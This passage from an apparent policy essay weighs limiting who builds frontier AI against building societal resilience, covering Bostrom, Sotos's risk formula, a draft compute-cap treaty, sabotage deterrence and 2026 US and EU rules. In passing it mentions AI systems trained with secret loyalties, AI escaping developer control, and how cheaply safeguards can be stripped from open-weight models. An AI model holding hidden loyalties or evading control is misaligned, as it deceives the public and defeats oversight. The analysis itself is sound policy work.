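- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal.
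- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or something equally bad. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

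The more harm one attack does, the harder a weapon can be to make and still endanger civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead make a germ that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

His hypothesis also covers dangers in a world of few builders. If the superpowers had been able to track each other's missile submarines during the Cold War, either might have attacked first out of fear that the other would. Similarly, if the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure, they might have gone ahead anyway because they feared that Hitler would. In such cases it may be enough to change the incentives or attitudes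 of a few governments, which is difficult but much easier than changing everybody's.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing them far more closely, and governing the world more effectively. He thinks halting all technological progress would be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous inventions relative to protective ones, but if attack remains easier than defence, this only delays the danger.

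Bostrom estimates that changing motives so that half as many people would destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation with some future technology. It could be one or thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people moves it by log₁₀2, or about 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the uncertainty covers six such steps, halving makes a difference in 0.3/6 = 5 percent of cases, or 10 percent if it covers three.

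According to Bostrom, extra caution from one developer would do almost nothing to reduce the risk in a world where any one of many people could cause devastation.

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates them with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Every country would have to take part, because an attacker could work from one that refused. Governments might also have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning.

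Bostrom does not recommend this. Such a system could help a dictator crush every rebellion, and if bad rulers took control of a world government, there would be nowhere left to try something better. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

Limiting the number of AI developers looks easier than watching everybody. A government that wants to stop people from misusing a closed model can watch a few data centres, but once the weights are public it may have to watch private computers and laboratories. This is a good reason to act before a dangerous capability spreads, though early restrictions still have drawbacks.

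### How risk grows with access

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a simple formula for how long a civilisation survives when some of its members could end it. Let E be the number of holders (people, groups or states able to end civilisation) and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

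C(y) = (1 − P)ᴱʸ.

If each holder has a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, the formula gives these results:

| Holders | Risk in one year | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 69 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 25 days |

Sotos estimates that almost 180,000 people each published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Far fewer could have engineered a dangerous organism, but a few new inventions might change that. To keep the total risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year, each person's annual chance of causing one could be no more than about one in a thousand if ten people had that ability, and about one in 18 million if 180,000 did.

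These results assume that the holders act independently, that they all have the same P, and that the first use ends civilisation. Sotos says that survival becomes less likely if P varies around the same average. This is true if P differs between holders. For example, one person who acquires the technology in order to use it makes catastrophe certain. But survival becomes more likely if everyone has the same unknown P. Suppose P is equally likely to be zero for everybody or 0.2 percent for everybody. The average is still 0.1 percent, but with ten thousand holders the risk in the first year is about 50 percent instead of nearly 100.

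The number of holders may also grow. If it starts at ten and doubles every year, the risk reaches 50 percent in less than six years instead of 69.

Defences can offset this growth, because E includes only holders who can get past them. If defences stopped all but ten of ten thousand holders, the annual risk would be 1 percent, the same as if only ten people had the technology. Sotos puts E for nuclear weapons at about two (the leaders of the United States and Russia), even though designs for the bomb are fairly well known.

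A world with few developers isn't always safer, since each may be more dangerous. Four developers with an annual risk of 1 percent each create a total risk of 3.9 percent a year, and so do 40,000 people with an annual risk of one in a million each. For loss of control, each of the few developers at the frontier may well pose a higher risk than developers behind it, because frontier developers build the most powerful systems, which nobody has experience with yet.

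### What can go wrong with few builders

The people who control the most powerful AI could use it to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some coups have failed because those people refused. AI systems that could do the same work might remove this obstacle. Their controllers could also train them to have secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the public while serving particular people.

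Competitors make it harder for one AI project to concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project could more easily keep its best systems to itself, and that fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty in them. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell good AI cheaply, which leaves the rest of the world less dependent on them. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government.

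A small group can also make a mistake that nobody else is in a position to notice. In 1954 the United States, one of the only governments that could build a hydrogen bomb, tested a new type in a test called Castle Bravo. Its scientists were some of the best nuclear scientists in the world, but they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the explosion. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons, and the explosion reached 15. Its fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

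More reviewers make such errors easier to catch. If each team that examines an AI system has a 50 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, five independent teams will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. Rival developers already do some of this reviewing, because they have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems. Outsiders can also compare rivals' safeguards. FAR.AI's tests showed that two of xAI's rivals had much better safeguards, so xAI could have had them too. If xAI had been the only developer, people might have thought that nobody could do better.

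A world with few builders could still have many inspectors. A government could license three developers and require each to give ten independent groups full access. The inspectors would see sensitive material, which would make leaks more likely, but they couldn't release a system of their own.

Limiting the number of builders also protects existing companies from competition. US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That is a reason to check who benefits from a proposed limit, though a rule can benefit large companies and still reduce the risk.

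### Should there be a single national project?

The most extreme way to reduce the number of builders would be to merge all Western work on AGI into one project, probably under the US government. Barnett and Scher expected such a project to prevent most misuse but not loss of control. Forethought is more doubtful about the benefits and more worried that the project would concentrate power.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though its own teams might still compete, and regulation could reduce racing without a merger. The project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Combining all the chips would speed up American progress, and a bigger lead would give the United States more time to pause when the danger was greatest. But China might respond by merging its own companies, stealing the project's work or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's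 advanced chips. A government that created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

Forethought says that bureaucracy and reduced innovation might slow a merged project. Some critics think the slowdown would be so large that it should be the main consideration in the debate. If safety mainly needs time, a slow and clumsy national project might be an advantage, as long as no foreign rival overtook it.

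It is also uncertain whether merging AI projects would make model weights harder to steal. Spies would have fewer security systems to attack, and the merged project could spend more on each one, but the spies would also have a stronger motive. Merging would therefore probably do more to keep the weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. A well-designed project might share some of that power, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But a project with enormous power could later abandon such arrangements, unlike a company with strong competitors, which has to keep serving its customers.

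An international project might seem less threatening to other countries, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects early work on how desirable one would be. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay that campaigns against building AGI, argues that no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting an immediate attack, because rivals would fear it whether or not its owners could control it. But when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union built its own bomb instead of attacking. The essay's argument is strongest if rivals believe that whoever builds AGI first will be able to disarm everyone else permanently.

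### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety depends on keeping AI in a few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should respond to catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, making society better able to prevent and withstand harm. They think drastic measures to control superintelligence could make matters much worse.

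The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls non-proliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the policy has failed for that model, and a society that relied on the policy may have no other protection. A policy of resilience spreads defences across many institutions, so one failure does less damage.

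Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises four proposed kinds of resilience. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society. The second builds the technical and political capacity that defences need. The third covers measures that help however AI develops, and the fourth covers measures that assume people keep control of it. The fourth kind would be of little use if a developer lost control of a system far more capable than the people defending against it.

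Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a serious practical problem with resilience, which is that it requires many more people and organisations to act than non-proliferation does. A government can call six AI companies to a meeting, but it can't do the same with every hospital, water company and software maintainer. They think extraordinary measures are appealing partly because American government is slow. They warn that politicians who neglect resilience now may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

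Project Glasswing supports both the case for non-proliferation and the case for resilience. It aimed to increase resilience by getting people to fix software, but it depended on Anthropic's decision to keep the model from attackers for a while. The two approaches are therefore not always alternatives.

In Sotos's terms, non-proliferation limits how many people get the technology, and resilience limits how many of them could succeed with it. Which works better probably depends on the weapon. Wide access seems acceptable for tools whose harm defenders can repair, such as most hacking tools. For something like Bostrom's germ, a defence that worked 999 times in 1,000 might not be enough.

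Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome, not estimating probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there was a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that resilience couldn't handle. That person might reasonably want some limits on access, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear weapons show that a very dangerous technology can stay with a few builders for a long time. Treaties and other efforts have helped keep them to nine states, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope for something similar with AI. They compare AI chips to uranium, because a government that controls a scarce ingredient can limit who builds the weapon.

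The nuclear record is less reassuring about whether a world with few builders is safe. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and scholars disagree about how much luck it took to survive the Cold War. Even if the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in war had been 3.6 percent every year since 1945, the chance of going 81 years without one being used would have been 5 percent, because 0.964⁸¹ ≈ 0.05. The record therefore rules out a very high annual risk, but the risk could still have been high enough to worry about.

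AI is also harder to confine than nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, which is impossible with a stolen bomb. The computation needed for a given AI capability falls severalfold each year, while physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. AI is in much wider demand than plutonium, with almost a billion users.

Deterrence also works differently for AI. Fear of retaliation can deter a state from starting a nuclear war, but it does not restrain an AI system that has escaped its developer's control or a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore most useful for the narrow question of whether governments can control a scarce physical ingredient. For AI, that depends on how long large numbers of chips remain necessary.

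### Which measures would reach the least careful developer?

The two ways to make the least careful developer less dangerous are to stop it from building and to force it to be more careful. The main proposals and laws differ in which developers they cover.

| Measure | Careless American frontier company | Careless foreign developer | Person modifying an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| International limit on training | Yes | Yes, if nearly all states enforce it | Only for large training runs |
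| Threats of sabotage between states | If a rival state objects | If a rival state objects | No |
| EU law | If it offers its models in the EU | If it offers its models in the EU | Rarely |
| California and New York law | If it is large enough | If it is large enough and operates there | No |
| White House accord | If it has signed | No | No |

#### A limit on computation

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

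The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. To enforce it, governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A secret group running 16 of them at half that speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴.

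The limits would have to tighten as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The draft therefore also prohibits some research on algorithms and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Detecting this research is the proposal's weakest point, because a few researchers are much harder to find than a large data center.

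The draft deals with careless foreign developers better than the other measures do. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want every country to take part, under threat of sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects.

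Even a worldwide treaty would do little to stop someone from removing the safeguards from a downloaded model. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the lower limit. This estimate uses the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. The treaty would mainly stop such people from getting better models.

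Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and could make some kinds of authoritarian rule easier. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to be disastrous. Someone who considers such a disaster unlikely could reasonably find the treaty far too strict.

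#### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already have a way to restrain one another. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with secret cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep this arrangement stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

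Attacks by rival states could stop a reckless national project, if the rivals noticed it in time and agreed that it was dangerous. They might not notice a careless company whose training runs looked much like everyone else's. They might also attack a careful project, because a powerful AI that its owners control perfectly is just as threatening to a rival state. If the careless developer is in a country with nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centre could start a war.

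For terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose non-proliferation instead. Governments would track chips, help companies protect their weights, and encourage them to block malicious users, much as DNA synthesis companies refuse orders for known pathogens. This could keep careless people from getting the next dangerous model, but only if no developer published a similar one. A single country that allowed such a release could undo much of the others' work.

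#### Minimum standards in law

A government can also let anyone build but require a minimum of care. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere or publishes the weights. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

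The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so models from efficient developers such as DeepSeek can fall below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, which would close this gap if officials acted quickly. But it generally treats a person who modifies somebody else's model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, and removing safeguards takes far less than that.

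California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Both laws cover the richest American companies, including careless ones. A foreign developer may fall outside them because it is too small or does no business in the state, and neither law covers hobbyists.

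Such laws also leave the choice of safeguards largely to the companies, so a company can follow a weak framework and still be dangerous. The laws may do more to speed up reporting, because a reporting deadline is easier to enforce than a duty to be careful.

#### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and a board committee will then review the results.

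CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed, on 3 December, to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

The accord covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, signed it. xAI is one of the companies with an F in the safety index. The accord does not cover the other four companies in the index, including DeepSeek and Mistral, which have the two lowest scores.

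The government also can't formally enforce the accord, as Baker Botts points out. President Trump called it "morally binding". However, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and might consider it deceptive for a company to claim controls it doesn't have. That could give the promises some force against a careless company that signed, but not against one that never promised anything.
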